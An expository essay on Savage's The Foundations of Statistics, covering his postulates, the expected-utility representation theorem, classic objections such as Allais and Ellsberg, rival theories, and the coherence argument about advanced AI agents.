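# Savage's The Foundations of Statistics and the argument that rational agents maximize expected utility

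## What Savage proved

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the result of each option depends on facts the chooser does not know. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the chooser multiplies the utility of each possible result (a number for how good it is) by its probability, then adds the products. The rule is easy to apply once the chooser has the probabilities and utilities, but it leaves open where they come from and why anyone should combine them this way.

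The American statistician Leonard J. Savage answered both questions with one theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972). He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven postulates chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The person need not have any probabilities or utilities in mind, because the proof constructs both from the preferences. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem. They call the quantity being maximized subjective expected utility, which is the average of an option's utilities, weighted by the person's own probabilities. The theorem is now often cited to support a larger claim, that any rational agent, human or artificial, must maximize expected utility. How far it supports that claim depends on what Savage assumed.

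Savage wanted to use the theorem in statistics. Most statisticians of the time held that probability applies only to events that repeat, such as tosses of a coin. On that view, nobody can assign a probability to a single hypothesis or use the results of an experiment to work out which of several actions has the best expected result. Savage took probability to be personal. It measures one individual's confidence in a proposition, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. Chapters 1 to 7 build a theory of personal probability and utility. In the other ten chapters, he hoped to show that the standard statistical methods of the day also made sense in terms of this theory, but he failed for one method after another. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he admits a "rash and unfulfilled promise" and lists almost all tail-area tests (the familiar tests of significance) among the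 ill-founded devices. He saw no need for radical changes to the first seven chapters, which contain the theorem.

Savage acknowledged that much of the material came from others. Frank Ramsey had already defined utility through the behavior of a person who obeys certain postulates. Bruno de Finetti supplied the personal view of probability and suggested that choices between bets could reveal a person's probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to build a utility scale from choices among gambles with known probabilities. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, credit Savage with the first complete derivation of both probability and utility from preferences.

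One can read the postulates as a prediction of what people do or as a standard for one's own choices. Savage thought the prediction was crude, useful in limited domains but often false. He mainly used the postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency", much as one uses logic to check one's beliefs. If he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h, and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and on inspection he gave up at least one of the three preferences. He had no proof that others must react the same way, and could only report his own introspection to someone who preferred personal taste to the postulates.

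### States, events, consequences and acts

Savage used the example of making an omelet to introduce his description of a choice. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish making the omelet. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened.

A state is a description of the world that covers every relevant aspect. Exactly one state is true. The two states here are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. An event is a set of states. A dozen doubtful eggs would give 4,096 states, and the event "exactly one egg is rotten" would contain twelve of them. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one act. The consequences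 below are Savage's, and the utilities in brackets are illustrative.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed (7.5) | five-egg omelet (8) |

Let p be your probability that the egg is rotten. The bowl has an expected utility of 10 − 10p, the saucer 9 − 2p, and throwing the egg away 7.5 + 0.5p. The bowl is best when p is below 1/8, the saucer when p is between 1/8 and 0.6, and throwing the egg away when p is above 0.6.

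Savage handled uncertainty about what an act will lead to by describing the states in more detail. If you are unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, each state must specify that as well as whether the egg is rotten, which makes four states instead of two. He included later decisions in the acts, so "break it into the bowl, and if that fails have toast" is one act. Taken to the limit, this approach would require each person to choose a single plan for a whole life. Savage called that utterly ridiculous as a practical demand, and in practice he relied on simplified problems, or "small worlds".

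The theorem covers far more acts than the three in the table. *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility* (Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen, 2023) points out that the preferences must rank every function from states to consequences, including purely hypothetical ones. For example, they must rank an act that yields a fine six-egg omelet if the egg is rotten and no omelet if it is good.

### The seven postulates

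The notation f ≽ g means that the person prefers act f to act g or is indifferent between them, f ≻ g means strict preference, and f ∼ g means indifference. The letters x and y stand for consequences, and also for the constant acts that give x or y in every state. For an event E, the act fEh matches f in states inside E and h in states outside it. So xEy is a bet that gives x if E occurs and y otherwise.

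P1 makes preference a ranking. The person can compare any two acts (completeness), and the comparisons are transitive. Savage considered dropping completeness but guessed that this would be a dead end.

> P1: For all f, g and h, either f ≽ g or g ≽ f; and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.

P2 is the main formal version of the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would not prefer f to g either knowing that an event occurs or knowing that it does not, you should not prefer f to g when you do not know. Suppose two bets both pay $5 if it rains and differ only if it stays dry. Under P2, raising the $5 to $50 in both bets cannot change which you prefer.

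> P2: For all f, g, h, h′ and E, fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

This lets us define preference given an event. The person finds f at least as good as g given E when fEh ≽ gEh, and by P2 the choice of h doesn't matter. An event is null when the person is indifferent among all acts given it, which means the person in effect treats it as virtually impossible.

Under P3, learning that an event obtains never alters the ranking of consequences.

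> P3: If E is not null, then x ≽ y given E if and only if x ≽ y.

Savage considered an apparent counterexample to P3. Before a picnic, someone who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both, chooses the suit, but would choose the racket on learning that there will be no water nearby. Savage replied that consequences, in his sense, are things like a swim with friends, or sitting by the water with a useless racket while the others swim, rather than owning a suit. The news about the site does not change which of these the person prefers. P3 is therefore partly a requirement on whoever describes the problem, who must include in each consequence everything that makes it better or worse.

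P4 concerns bets. If you would rather stake a prize on A than on B, you would do so whatever the prize.

> P4: If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then xAy ≽ xBy if and only if x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′.

P5 excludes only the person who does not care what happens.

> P5: There are consequences x and y such that x ≻ y.

P6 is a continuity condition. If you prefer act f to act g, then for any consequence, however good or bad, it must be possible to divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing f or g to give that consequence on any one event would leave your preference the same.

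> P6: If f ≻ g, then for every consequence x there is a partition of the states into events E₁, …, Eₙ such that, for every i, xEᵢf ≻ g and f ≻ xEᵢg.

To make P6 plausible, Savage imagined tossing a coin, not necessarily a fair one, so many times that any particular sequence of heads and tails becomes too improbable to matter. P6 rules out consequences of infinite value. Savage observed that anyone who would cross the street to greet a friend, and so accept a small risk of death, does not believe that death is infinitely bad, even if they say so. P6 also requires infinitely many states. The omelet problem has only two, so the theorem applies to it only if the description is enlarged, for example by adding an endless series of coin tosses.

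Under P7, if you find act f at least as good as each consequence that act g could give you, you must find f at least as good as g. This postulate matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

> P7: If f ≽ g(s) given E for every state s in E, then f ≽ g given E; and if g(s) ≽ f given E for every s in E, then g ≽ f given E.

Baccelli and Hartmann observe that the informal sure-thing principle motivates P3 and P7 as well as P2. Some textbooks use Peter Fishburn's version of P7, which has strict preference in the "if" clause. Wakker (2020), in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7*, proved that this version is equivalent to Savage's given P1, P2 and P6.

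### The theorem

If a person's preferences satisfy P1 to P7, there are a probability P on the events and a utility function u on the consequences such that, for all acts f and g,

> f ≽ g if and only if ∫ u(f(s)) dP(s) ≥ ∫ u(g(s)) dP(s).

Each integral is the expected utility of an act, the same weighted sum as in the omelet example but extended to infinitely many states. The theorem concerns the pattern of a person's preferences, not how the person arrives at them, so someone who has never calculated an average can satisfy its conditions.

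Exactly one probability fits the preferences. It is finitely additive, meaning that if two events cannot both occur, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. Most of mathematical probability also assumes that such sums hold for infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events. Savage chose not to assume this, which can have strange results. For example, Harju and colleagues use a probability on the positive integers that gives 1/2 to the odd numbers, 1/3 to the multiples of three, and so on. Each integer then has probability zero, though the set of all of them has probability one.

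The utility function is fixed up to its scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If u fits the preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. In the omelet table, the bowl beats the saucer by 1 if the egg is good and loses to it by 7 if the egg is rotten, so you switch from bowl to saucer when the probability of a rotten egg reaches 1/8. Doubling every utility and adding 3 leaves the switch at 1/8, because the ratio of those two differences stays the same. Squaring the utilities keeps the six consequences in the same order but moves the switch to 19/68, about 0.28. Preferences among acts therefore determine much more than a ranking of consequences.

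### The proof in outline

Savage first defines probability in terms of preference. He imagined a man who has just taken a brown egg and a white egg out of his icebox. We offer him a dollar if he picks an egg that proves good, and we will swap both eggs for good ones in any case, so that only the dollar depends on his guess. If he picks the brown egg, then for him the brown egg is more probably good than the white one. In general, A is at least as probable as B for a person when xAy ≽ xBy, where x is a better consequence than y. This definition needs P4, because without it a person might bet on the brown egg when the prize is a dollar and on the white one when it is a penny.

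Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, works through the proof that this order of events behaves as probability should. P1 and P4 make it a complete and transitive ranking. By P3 no event ranks below the impossible event, and by P5 the certain event ranks above it. The most important property, which comes from P2, is that if an event D overlaps neither A nor B, then "A or D" is at least as probable as "B or D" exactly when A is at least as probable as B. Bets on A and on B both pay the lesser prize y if D occurs. Changing that payment to the greater prize x turns them into bets on "A or D" and "B or D", and by P2 their order stays the same.

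Savage derives numerical probabilities by comparing events with fine partitions. Suppose one of ten lottery tickets will win and you have no preference about which one to bet on, so each has probability 1/10. If you would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on tickets 1 to 6, but would rather bet on tickets 1 to 7 than on rain, your probability of rain is between 0.6 and 0.7. A lottery with 1,000 equally likely tickets would narrow that range to 0.001, and as the number of tickets grows, the bounds converge to a single number.

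De Finetti had assumed that the states can be divided into as many equally probable events as one likes. Savage derived this from P6. He proved that every event can be split into two equally probable parts, so the set of states can be halved again and again. He also proved that an event ranked as more probable always gets a strictly higher numerical probability. Some condition like P6 is needed, because a ranking of finitely many events can have all the properties listed two paragraphs above and still fit no probability, even approximately. Savage reported in a note to the 1972 edition that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had shown this, answering a question left open in the first edition.

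To derive utility, Savage first proved that you are indifferent between two acts with finitely many consequences if they give each consequence the same probability. If you think a coin fair, winning $100 on heads is as good as winning $100 on tickets 1 to 5 out of ten. He could therefore replace an act with a gamble, which is a list of consequences with a probability for each, and from here he followed von Neumann and Morgenstern closely. For any consequence in the omelet table between the best and the worst, there is exactly one probability at which you are indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble that gives the best consequence with that probability and the worst otherwise. That probability serves as its utility. The 9 in the table means that you are indifferent between a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of the omelet without the washing-up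 and a 0.1 chance of no omelet at all.

The rule of averaging utilities by probability then follows by substitution. If the egg is rotten with probability 1/2, using the saucer gives you even chances of a consequence worth 9 and a consequence worth 7. When you replace each with the gamble between the best and worst consequences you find equally good, the saucer becomes a 0.8 chance of the best consequence and a 0.2 chance of the worst. By the same steps, the bowl gives a 0.5 chance of the best consequence and throwing the egg away gives a 0.775 chance, so you prefer the saucer. The saucer's 0.8 is its expected utility, 8, divided by 10. The substitution relies on P2 because it changes only one part of a gamble, and P6 ensures that a matching probability always exists.

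Abdellaoui and Wakker consider this route through gambles a detour. They derive expected utility for such acts directly from P1 to P5 and two consequences of P6 that are together weaker than P6 itself. Their version covers some problems with finitely many states, so part of P6 is needed for Savage's method of proof but not for expected utility.

P1 to P6 still permit some strange preferences among acts with infinitely many consequences. Harju and colleagues adapt an example of Savage's in which states and consequences are both the positive integers. The person values an act by the probability that its consequence exceeds n, in the limit as n grows, minus the probability of getting 1. An act that gives s in each state s then scores 1. An act that gives s in the even states and 2 in the odd ones scores 1/2, and no consequence received for certain scores above 0. So the person finds the second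 act better than any consequence the first could give, yet prefers the first. P7 forbids this. With P7, Savage could divide the range of an act's utilities into narrow intervals, use the ends of the intervals to bound the act's value from above and below, and show that this value equals the expected utility.

That argument covers acts whose utilities stay within fixed limits, and in 1954 Savage left open whether utility itself has limits. He and Fishburn later found, to Savage's surprise, that the postulates imply it does. The reason is similar to the example just given. If utility had no upper limit, one could build an act with ever better consequences at ever smaller probabilities, so good that the person preferred it to any single consequence. If the act were then made slightly worse in one event of positive probability, it would still be better than every consequence of the original.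 P7 would therefore make it at least as good as the original, which contradicts its being worse. The same reasoning shows that utility has a lower limit.

P7 also makes P3 redundant, which went unnoticed for more than sixty years until Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from the other six postulates. His note misstated P5 and P6. Frahm and Hartmann (2023) corrected them in *Erratum to “Savage’s P3 Is Redundant”*, and the result did not change. Harju and colleagues then showed that none of the other six postulates can be dropped. For each one, they constructed a set of preferences that violates it but satisfies all the others. For example, a person who judges every act only by what it gives in state 1 violates P6 alone. Harju and colleagues suggest that the redundancy went unnoticed partly because courses usually teach the theorem for acts with finitely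 many consequences. In that setting, P7 is unnecessary and P3 does not follow from the rest.

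## Objections to the postulates and the theories that drop them

### The sure-thing principle

The best-known objections to Savage's theorem concern P2, the formal version of the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced the principle with a businessman who is considering buying a property and believes that the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without knowing who will win. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that "finds such ready acceptance", except perhaps the idea that preferences form a ranking.

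Savage could not make his informal sure-thing principle a postulate, because it refers to what a person would prefer if they knew something, and his theory has no term for knowledge. P2 instead compares acts that differ only if a certain event occurs. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that Savage's example of the businessman does not match P2 directly, since the businessman considers two acts and P2 concerns four.

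The missing steps compare both options with a conditional contract, under which he buys only if the Democrat wins. Buying outright differs from this contract only if the Republican wins, and in that case he would rather buy, so he prefers buying outright to the contract. The contract differs from not buying only if the Democrat wins, and in that case too he would rather buy, so he prefers the contract to not buying. By transitivity, he prefers buying outright to not buying. In each comparison, P2 allows him to ignore the election result for which the two options are the same.

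The reasoning fails if the purchase affects who wins. Suppose buying has a utility of 10 if the Republican wins and 2 if the Democrat wins, while not buying has a utility of 9 if the Republican wins and 1 if the Democrat wins. Buying is better by 1 whoever wins. But suppose the purchase would cause a scandal that cuts the Republican's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.2. Buying then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, while not buying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4.

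Savage's framework excludes such cases. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) explicitly assumes that neither the decision nor the menu of options alters the state of the world. The businessman can meet this condition by describing the states in more detail. The three states could be that the Republican wins whatever the businessman does (probability 0.2), wins only if he does not buy (0.6), or loses whatever he does (0.2). The expected utilities are again 3.6 for buying and 7.4 for not buying. But in the second state, buying gives 2 and not buying gives 9, so buying is no longer better in every state and the sure-thing principle doesn't apply.

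### Allais's gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate P2 even though nothing they do affects the state. Savage discussed a version with these probabilities:

| Gamble | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose gamble 1, a certain $500,000, over gamble 2 because, in their view, a chance of a larger fortune does not make up for even a small risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people choose gamble 4 over gamble 3 because the chances of winning are nearly equal and gamble 4's prize is five times as large.

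No utility function fits both choices. Write u(0), u(0.5) and u(2.5) for the utilities of the status quo, $500,000 and $2,500,000. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires

> u(0.5) > 0.10u(2.5) + 0.89u(0.5) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0.5) from both sides leaves

> 0.11u(0.5) > 0.10u(2.5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 requires

> 0.10u(2.5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(0.5) + 0.89u(0),

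and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

> 0.10u(2.5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(0.5),

which is the reverse. Ordinary risk aversion, in the sense that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, cannot explain the pattern, since the contradiction holds for any utilities at all.

Savage's own first reaction was to prefer gambles 1 and 4. He then imagined carrying out the gambles with a lottery of 100 numbered tickets:

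| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the draw produces one of tickets 12 to 100, Savage's choice within either pair makes no difference. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, for which both pairs offer the same choice between a certain $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept his preference for gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. He still felt drawn to his first answer but believed he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because $2,228.41 seems hardly more, until he realizes that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car.

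The disagreement is over tickets 12 to 100 in the lottery. Only their prize changes between the first choice and the second, and it changes equally for both options. But the only reason in the example for ignoring those tickets is P2 itself. Someone who values certainty can reply that those 89 tickets help make the $500,000 guaranteed in gamble 1, and that neither option in the second choice offers such a guarantee. Savage could not prove this person wrong. He accepted that anyone who keeps such preferences after thorough deliberation "must abandon, or modify, the principle".

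One can also keep both the preferences and P2 by redescribing the consequences. Getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune may be worse than just getting nothing. If the status quo, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have utilities of 0, 10 and 12, the common choices maximize expected utility as long as getting nothing with regret has a utility below −10.

Savage had reinterpreted the example of the bathing suit and the tennis racket in a similar way. He also discussed a flier who risks his life in a stunt, apparently for nothing, but who may need to prove his courage to his colleagues or to himself. Savage thought such reinterpretations could be reasonable, or so strained that they make the theory a tautology, and he knew of no firm rule for telling which. P2 rules out nothing if every violation is treated as a sign of some overlooked consequence.

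### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's gambles have known probabilities, and no assignment of utilities can explain the choices people commonly make between them. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described choices that are inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities. In his example, someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

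| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. With only two prizes, the bet with the higher probability of winning has the higher expected utility, whatever the utilities. So the first preference requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which means P(black) > P(red), so no assignment of probabilities satisfies both.

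The choices also violate P2, because each pair of bets pays the same if the ball is yellow. Pawitan and Lee explain P2 with a horse race that has the same payoffs, where ignoring the third horse seems harmless. In the urn, however, paying $100 for yellow changes how much people know about their chances. Adding yellow to a bet on black changes the probability of winning from somewhere between 0 and 2/3 to exactly 2/3. Adding it to a bet on red changes the probability from exactly 1/3 to somewhere between 1/3 and 1. Someone who dislikes unknown chances therefore has a reason to let the yellow payment affect the choice.

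Ellsberg called this feature of the choice "ambiguity". It depends on how much information a person has about the probabilities and how reliable and consistent that information is. Savage had already conceded in his book that we feel surer of some probabilities than of others and that his theory could not express the difference.

Ellsberg had put his questions to economists and statisticians informally, not in a controlled experiment. Paul Samuelson obeyed the postulates, Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa violated them and felt guilty. Several people who had been committed to the postulates stood by their violations after reconsidering, and Ellsberg reports that Savage was one of them when last tested. By Savage's own standard, such considered preferences count against P2.

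Many later experiments found the same pattern. But Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cites several experiments, including one of his own, that found little aversion to ambiguity. The aversion seems to depend on whether subjects suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw, and another study found that merely asking subjects if they trusted the experimenter increased it. Subjects who suspect a trick face a different choice from the one in the table, so some of the apparent violations may not be real. But Binmore adds that removing suspicion is not enough for expected utility to predict choices reasonably well. The experimenter must also screen out subjects who fail other tests of rationality.

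### Small worlds

The problems so far came with their states and consequences already listed, but outside such examples someone has to choose them. In principle the theory covers a whole life in one plan, but Savage thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was too much to plan this way. People who apply the theory therefore use small worlds. Savage could give no general rules for choosing these and left the choice to judgment and experience.

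Savage's example is Jones, who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep his money. The value of each option depends on things Jones does not know, though it is natural to treat the three as certain consequences. The convertible is more fragile, and makes up for that only if he manages to take a long vacation somewhere warm. He would regret buying either car if illness in the family left him short of money, and would be glad of either if prices rose sharply. A consequence in the small world of this decision is therefore an act with uncertain consequences in the larger world.

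Savage's method can distort probabilities when a prize is worth more in some states than in others. Suppose Jones thinks a dry summer and a wet one equally likely. Winning the convertible would be worth 3 to him in a dry summer and 1 in a wet one, and winning nothing is worth 0. A ticket that wins the car if the summer is dry has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A ticket that wins the same car with probability q, in a lottery whose outcome doesn't depend on the weather, has an expected utility of q × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 2q. Jones is indifferent between them when q = 0.75. Savage's method, which measures probabilities by comparison with lottery tickets, therefore gives a dry summer a probability of 3/4, although in the larger world his probability is 1/2.

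If the only consequences are winning the car and winning nothing, and the states also include an endless series of coin tosses, this small world satisfies all seven postulates. Savage called such a case a pseudo-microcosm, and used "microcosm" for a small world whose probabilities match those of the larger one. He proved that the small-world probability of an event equals its real probability times the average advantage of the better prize over the worse one if the event occurs, divided by the overall average advantage. For Jones, this is 1/2 × 3 ÷ 2 = 3/4.

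Jones still ranks the car tickets correctly, but he goes wrong if he uses the 3/4 for bets with other prizes. If small sums of cash are worth the same to him in any weather, he should pay at most $50 for a ticket that pays $100 in a dry summer, but with the 3/4 he would pay up to $75. He cannot detect the mistake from his choices among car tickets, because they fit a probability of 1/2 with a car worth 3 in a dry summer and 1 otherwise just as well as a probability of 3/4 with a car worth 2 in any weather. If cash is added to the prizes, he violates P4, because he would rather stake the car on a dry summer but does not care which summer he stakes the cash on.

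The theorem yields a single probability only because it treats the utility of a consequence as the same in every state. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) reports that Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that his section on small worlds reflected his awareness of difficulties with this assumption. In the book, Savage thought the risk of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm was remote. A lottery drum is safe, for example, because the number drawn does not affect what a car is worth to the winner. But he could find no usable test that worked without detailed knowledge of the larger world, and he called this "ground for caution".

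Binmore concludes that Savage's theory is rational only in small worlds. On his reading, people begin with gut feelings, not probabilities. They ask what they would believe after each possible course of events, find that the answers conflict, and adjust the answers until they are consistent. A single set of probabilities summarizes their beliefs only after this adjustment. Nobody can do this for events they have not thought of, such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Binmore also notes that consistency is not the only aim of rational belief. Physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, which conflict where they overlap, because each is accurate in its own domain.

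Binmore supports his objection with Savage's phrase "utterly ridiculous", but Savage was describing the attempt to plan a whole life, and he still considered the idealized theory worth studying. The objection does not depend on the quotation, because Savage never explained how someone could reach consistent preferences about possibilities they had not considered.

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) contends that Savage's argument about how people ought to choose relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted. He is responding to a common belief that the argument is unaffected by these experiments, which have shown that people often violate the postulates. In his view, people construct their probabilities, preferences and small worlds as they work on a problem. Someone who analyzes a decision by expected utility is arguing that it resembles a gambler's choice in a pure game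 of chance. He considers the analogy sometimes convincing, but thinks a different argument can be better.

A defender can answer that anyone who makes a decision has to simplify it. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, makes this reply to supporters of Conviction Narrative Theory, who believe that people use stories to choose under deep uncertainty. He accuses them of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing in the large world but praise their own for how it handles small ones. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which a limited picture of the world is adequate for a given decision. These replies weaken the case for switching to a rival theory, but they do not show that the probabilities from any particular small world are right.

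### Uncertainty about mathematics

Savage's person also has to be perfect at logic, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. In a footnote, Savage concedes that such a person cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions, meaning those that someone could in principle prove or disprove. This follows from how the theory represents uncertainty. You can be unsure whether an egg is rotten because it is rotten in some states and good in others. But the ten-thousandth decimal digit of π is the same in every logically possible state, so the proposition that it is 7 is true in all of them or in none. Its probability is therefore 1 or 0, even for someone who has never calculated the digit and would bet on 7 at nine to one.

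The mathematician George Pólya had sketched a formal theory of the probability of mathematical conjectures, but Savage inferred that such a theory could not fully succeed. De Finetti was more hopeful. In the 1972 edition, Savage added that Ian Hacking had argued that a formal theory could include mathematical uncertainty.

The problem extends beyond mathematics, because a person with limited time must also decide how long to think. Savage saw that it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that takes time and effort. But he suspected that this would lead to an endless regress, presumably because the person would also have to decide how long to spend deciding how long to think. He therefore pretended that thinking takes no time or effort.

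### Theories that start from Savage

Despite these objections, Savage's theory became the standard account of rational choice in economics. According to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, economists replaced their traditional utility maximizer with a "Bayesian" decision-maker, who has a probability for every possible event and revises it by Bayes's rule as information arrives. *Great Expectations. Part I* proves that a sufficiently general form of expected utility can represent any preferences. Savage's version therefore gets its content from its postulates. They also give critics precise claims to reject, and many later theories differ from his in which postulates they drop.

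Rank-dependent utility and Lara Buchak's similar risk-weighted utility drop P2 to allow for Allais's choices. In both theories, the value of a gamble is the utility of its worst consequence plus each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If instead r(p) = p², and the status quo, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then gamble 1 scores 1, gamble 2 scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, gamble 3 scores 0.11² = 0.0121, and gamble 4 scores 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. Gamble 1 therefore ranks above gamble 2, and gamble 4 above gamble 3, which matches the common preferences.

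Dropping P2 in this way makes the problem of small worlds worse. With r(p) = p², a gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2 has the value (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If the two worse consequences are merged into one, that consequence is an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth 1/4, and the value of the gamble becomes 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. The value changes although only the description of the gamble is different. Under expected utility, the value is 1 with either description.

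Maxmin expected utility drops P2 to allow for Ellsberg's choices. The agent has a set of probabilities and judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the $100 prize has a utility of 1, the lowest expected utility is 1/3 for the bet on red, 0 for black, 2/3 for black or yellow, and 1/3 for red or yellow. Binmore objects that people who have failed to make their beliefs consistent may not have even a set of probabilities.

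| Theory | What it drops | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted or rank-dependent utility | P2 | Weights each improvement by a function of the probability of getting at least that much |
| Maxmin expected utility | P2 | Judges each act by its lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities |
| State-dependent utility | P3 and P4 | Maximizes expected utility, but a consequence can be worth more in one state than in another |
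| Richard Jeffrey's theory | The separation of acts from states | Weights the results of an act by their probabilities given that act |
| Truman Bewley's theory | Completeness (half of P1) | Prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability in a set |

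## Does avoiding sure loss require maximizing expected utility?

The only argument given so far to someone who rejects one of Savage's postulates is that the postulate is appealing on reflection. Money-pump arguments offer a different kind of reason by describing a series of trades that an agent violating some postulate would accept, and that would leave it worse off by its own standards. If every such violation could be exploited, a capable agent would have a practical reason to maximize expected utility, whatever it thought of the postulates.

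Writers on AI have used this idea to predict how advanced systems will behave. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out their argument, usually called the coherence argument, roughly as follows:

1. There are theorems which show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility.
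2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley traces the first premise to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro proposed in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) to derive expected utility from "a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms", and repeated the claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

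The best-known version is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky claims that failing to look like an expected-utility maximizer "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". But he adds in a footnote that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist, not the theorems themselves.

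### What the theorems prove

Savage's theorem does not support the first premise. It concerns agents that satisfy the seven postulates and implies nothing about what an agent loses by violating them. The same is true of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Yudkowsky's readers often cite.

Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they apply to beliefs. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to heads and 0.7 to tails. You offer this person 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept and are certain to lose 0.2 apples. This is a reason to have probabilities that sum to 1, but not a reason to have complete preferences or to value gambles by their expected utility, since the example assumes that the person already does both.

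Yudkowsky regards the complete class theorem, proved by the statistician Abraham Wald, as the real argument for expected utility. The theorem concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible sets of circumstances.

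In the omelet problem, suppose breaking the egg into the bowl has a utility of 10 if the egg is good and 0 if it is rotten, and using the saucer has utilities of 9 and 7. Suppose a third option has utilities of 9.4 and 3. Neither the bowl nor the saucer is better than the third option in both states. But if you toss a coin to choose between the bowl and the saucer, your expected utility is 9.5 if the egg is good and 3.5 if it is rotten, which is better in both states. There is also no probability of a rotten egg that would make the third option the best of the three. The bowl has a higher expected utility than the third option whenever that probability is below 1/6, and the saucer does whenever it is above 1/11.

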